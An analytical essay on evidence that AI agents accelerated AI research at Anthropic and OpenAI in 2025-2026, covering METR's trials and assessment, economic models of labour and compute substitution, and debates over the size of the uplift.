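METR ran a trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2 to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because today's agents are much better than the tools of early 2025. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

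METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, partly because the pay was lower ($50 an hour instead of $150). Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most. Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

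Other methods don't require persuading people to give up AI, but they have their own weaknesses. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. However, the staff had chosen to give these tasks to Claude, and might not have done some of them otherwise. A later survey by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately, since doing a task in a tenth of the time adds little value if the task was hardly worth doing.

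The labour uplift at AI companies in early 2026 could therefore have been from modest to about 4x. The best-controlled evidence is also the oldest, and comes from open-source developers who weren't doing AI research.

### When researchers outnumber the chips

Even an accurate figure for labour uplift wouldn't give the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A simple model treats the two as inputs to the rate of software progress, R, which is how quickly a company finds compute multipliers:

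R = L^a × C^(1−a).

Here L is labour, C is experiment compute, and both start at 1. The exponent a sets how much labour matters. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's version, in which a is 0.55.

Ten times the labour with the same chips then gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. A company that wants to double its progress through labour alone needs an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), which is also about 3.5. The fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll would slightly more than double progress, and the 2.8-fold uplift from the code calculation would multiply it by about 1.8.

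The model assumes that more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. A team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from each result. This must have some limit. If neither input could replace the other, progress would depend only on the scarcer one, R = min(L, C), and a company short of chips would gain nothing from ten times the labour until it bought more chips.

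Economists cover the cases in between with a more general formula:

R = (aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the simpler formula above. With a at 0.55 and a fixed supply of chips, the results are:

| Elasticity σ | Progress with 10× labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
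| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| 1 (the simple model) | 3.5× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8× | No limit |

At 0.5, the formula is again Amdahl's law, with experiment compute as the part that never speeds up. The choice between 0.5 and 1 determines whether a company with a million AI researchers and no new chips would soon stop accelerating.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were good substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, meaning that adding one was of little use without adding the other. The sample was small, and the companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Even a precise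 estimate might not hold for a laboratory full of AI agents, because no company in those years had anything like ten times the labour per chip.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve, rather than the inputs. METR did this for its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but they could not freely explore the company's systems or its unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations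 and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the key evidence, saying this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted material. It also warns that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

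The main public evidence of faster AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is a speedup of about 2 times, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

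The result depends partly on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding its newer unreleased models raised this to 1.9. The unreleased models make it hard to argue, as one could from public models alone, that progress jumped once when Mythos appeared and otherwise kept its old pace. The data could still reflect both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. Because the jump happens only once, the lasting acceleration may be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

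Adding models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the answer makes a large difference. Under the model with a at 0.55, making software progress 1.4 times as fast requires a labour uplift of only about 1.8.

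METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate, so readers have to take much of this on trust. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence about what caused it.

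Some of Anthropic's own statements point the same way. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2. According to that version, the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The result surprised at least one well-informed outsider, Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

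The exact values of these figures matter because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Did researchers become ten times as productive?

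If AI doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The first step separates chips from ideas. Effective compute is training compute times compute multipliers, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add:

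g = g_compute + g_multipliers.

Researchers affect only the second term, the multipliers. For g to double while training compute grows at its old rate, the multipliers must grow 1 + g/g_multipliers times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if they previously accounted for half the growth, and 2.5 times if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

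The next step is to estimate how much labour uplift a given acceleration requires. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute stays on its old path. The uplift then has to be the square of the acceleration, so making progress two to three times as fast requires an uplift of 4 to 9. She also allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a company that makes discoveries faster uses up the easy ones sooner and needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. She guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, the uplift may need to be about 10. For comparison, Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

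An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff usually would, because people get in one another's way. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If better models keep raising the uplift, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

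The agreement between 10 and 12 offers limited reassurance, because participants in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed and Cotra's figure depends on a chain of assumptions. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, no amount of labour could make the multipliers grow 2.5 times as fast with the old supply of chips. So either labour and compute substitute for each other more easily than that, or something besides labour also increased.

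Tadepalli argues that experiment compute increased. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company increases experiment compute by the same factor, then

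R = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in those proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for extra experiment compute.

This also lowers the uplift needed to double the pace. For the multipliers to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, K has to be only 2.5 to 3, before allowing for harder ideas. With a fixed supply of chips and the same exponents, the uplift would have to be between 5.3 and 7.4. The same acceleration could therefore mean that researchers are three times or ten times as productive, depending on how many chips they had.

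Comments by Anthropic's staff fit Tadepalli's account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a Claude-written summary of his argument, quotes one researcher who is limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. Another describes trying ten ideas at once to see which work. But Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, since METR's public report doesn't give the figure.

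The weakest assumption is that extra chips always cost the same. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from customers and the next training run, which becomes harder the more it takes. If the cost of each additional chip rises steeply, the company will add fewer, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. By Tadepalli's figures, that share returns to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of experiment compute. That seems steep, although companies were competing hard for chips in 2026.

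The two sides are also partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the chips because agents had made them more useful, it would have had neither gain without agents, and METR could fairly attribute both to AI. Tadepalli's 44% is a narrower measure of how much of the acceleration would remain if the agents had arrived but experiment compute had grown no faster than before. METR's way of counting is reasonable for explaining the past year. Tadepalli's is more useful for predicting the next few years, because a company can copy an agent in seconds but has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity.

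### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

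The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some figures from *The jagged frontier*, a follow-up that OpenAI published in November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An AI intern that needs help with about half of its research tasks could still be useful, especially if it can work on twenty at once, but it isn't comparable to a junior colleague who can be left alone for days.

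The inference result is surprising, given how well agents do on kernels. Inference software has many interacting parts, and a part that is fast on its own can slow down the whole system. That may explain the difference, but agents' general weakness at large, loosely specified tasks would also explain it.

OpenAI's best-known figure, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, also needs correction because it measures running time, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends the same time finding a better optimiser. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity do, because research has many other bottlenecks.

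Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so the simple model's distinction between labour and compute is becoming less clear. A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more agents to think up experiments and running more experiments.

### A doubled pace without a new paradigm

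All of these figures are possible without agents having invented a new way of building AI. If agents let a company's researchers test five times as many changes to the training recipe, and the usual share of those changes worked, the company's models would improve faster, even if every idea came from a person and was at most a modest adjustment. The capabilities index measures only how well the finished models perform, so it couldn't show whether the improvement came from such adjustments or from a successor to the Transformer.

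One employee's description in *When AI builds itself* matches the less dramatic case. The employee wrote that humans have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. This is one person's view from around May 2026, before the models that produced the autumn's mathematical results, but in it the company was accelerating, apparently without agents contributing the main ideas.

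An older paradigm, discovered by people, may even have caused much of the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that dates from 2024) that the best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Most of this speedup came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. So each company had one doubling, and Anthropic's may simply be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

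Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, months before its trend changed, so this explanation works only if the company scaled up reasoning training much later than it first used it. That is plausible, and it is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. But METR, which has seen the redacted data that nostalgebraist hasn't, still thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Reasoning training probably contributed more at the start and agents more later.

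In 2024, when agents were too weak to do much research, one new paradigm found by people roughly doubled the pace of progress across the industry. Two years later, agents and extra chips may have done about the same at one company by speeding up work on existing methods. This rough comparison suggests that a year of cheap, nonstop engineering can add as much to progress as a major new idea, at least while there are enough existing methods to improve.

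To separate the two, outsiders would need to know which changes went into each model, how large a compute multiplier each one gave, and whether a person or an agent proposed it. The NanoGPT speedrun has a public history of this kind, so METR could sort the speedrun's records into imported, adapted and invented ideas. Anthropic presumably has much of this information about Claude, but it would also help a competitor.
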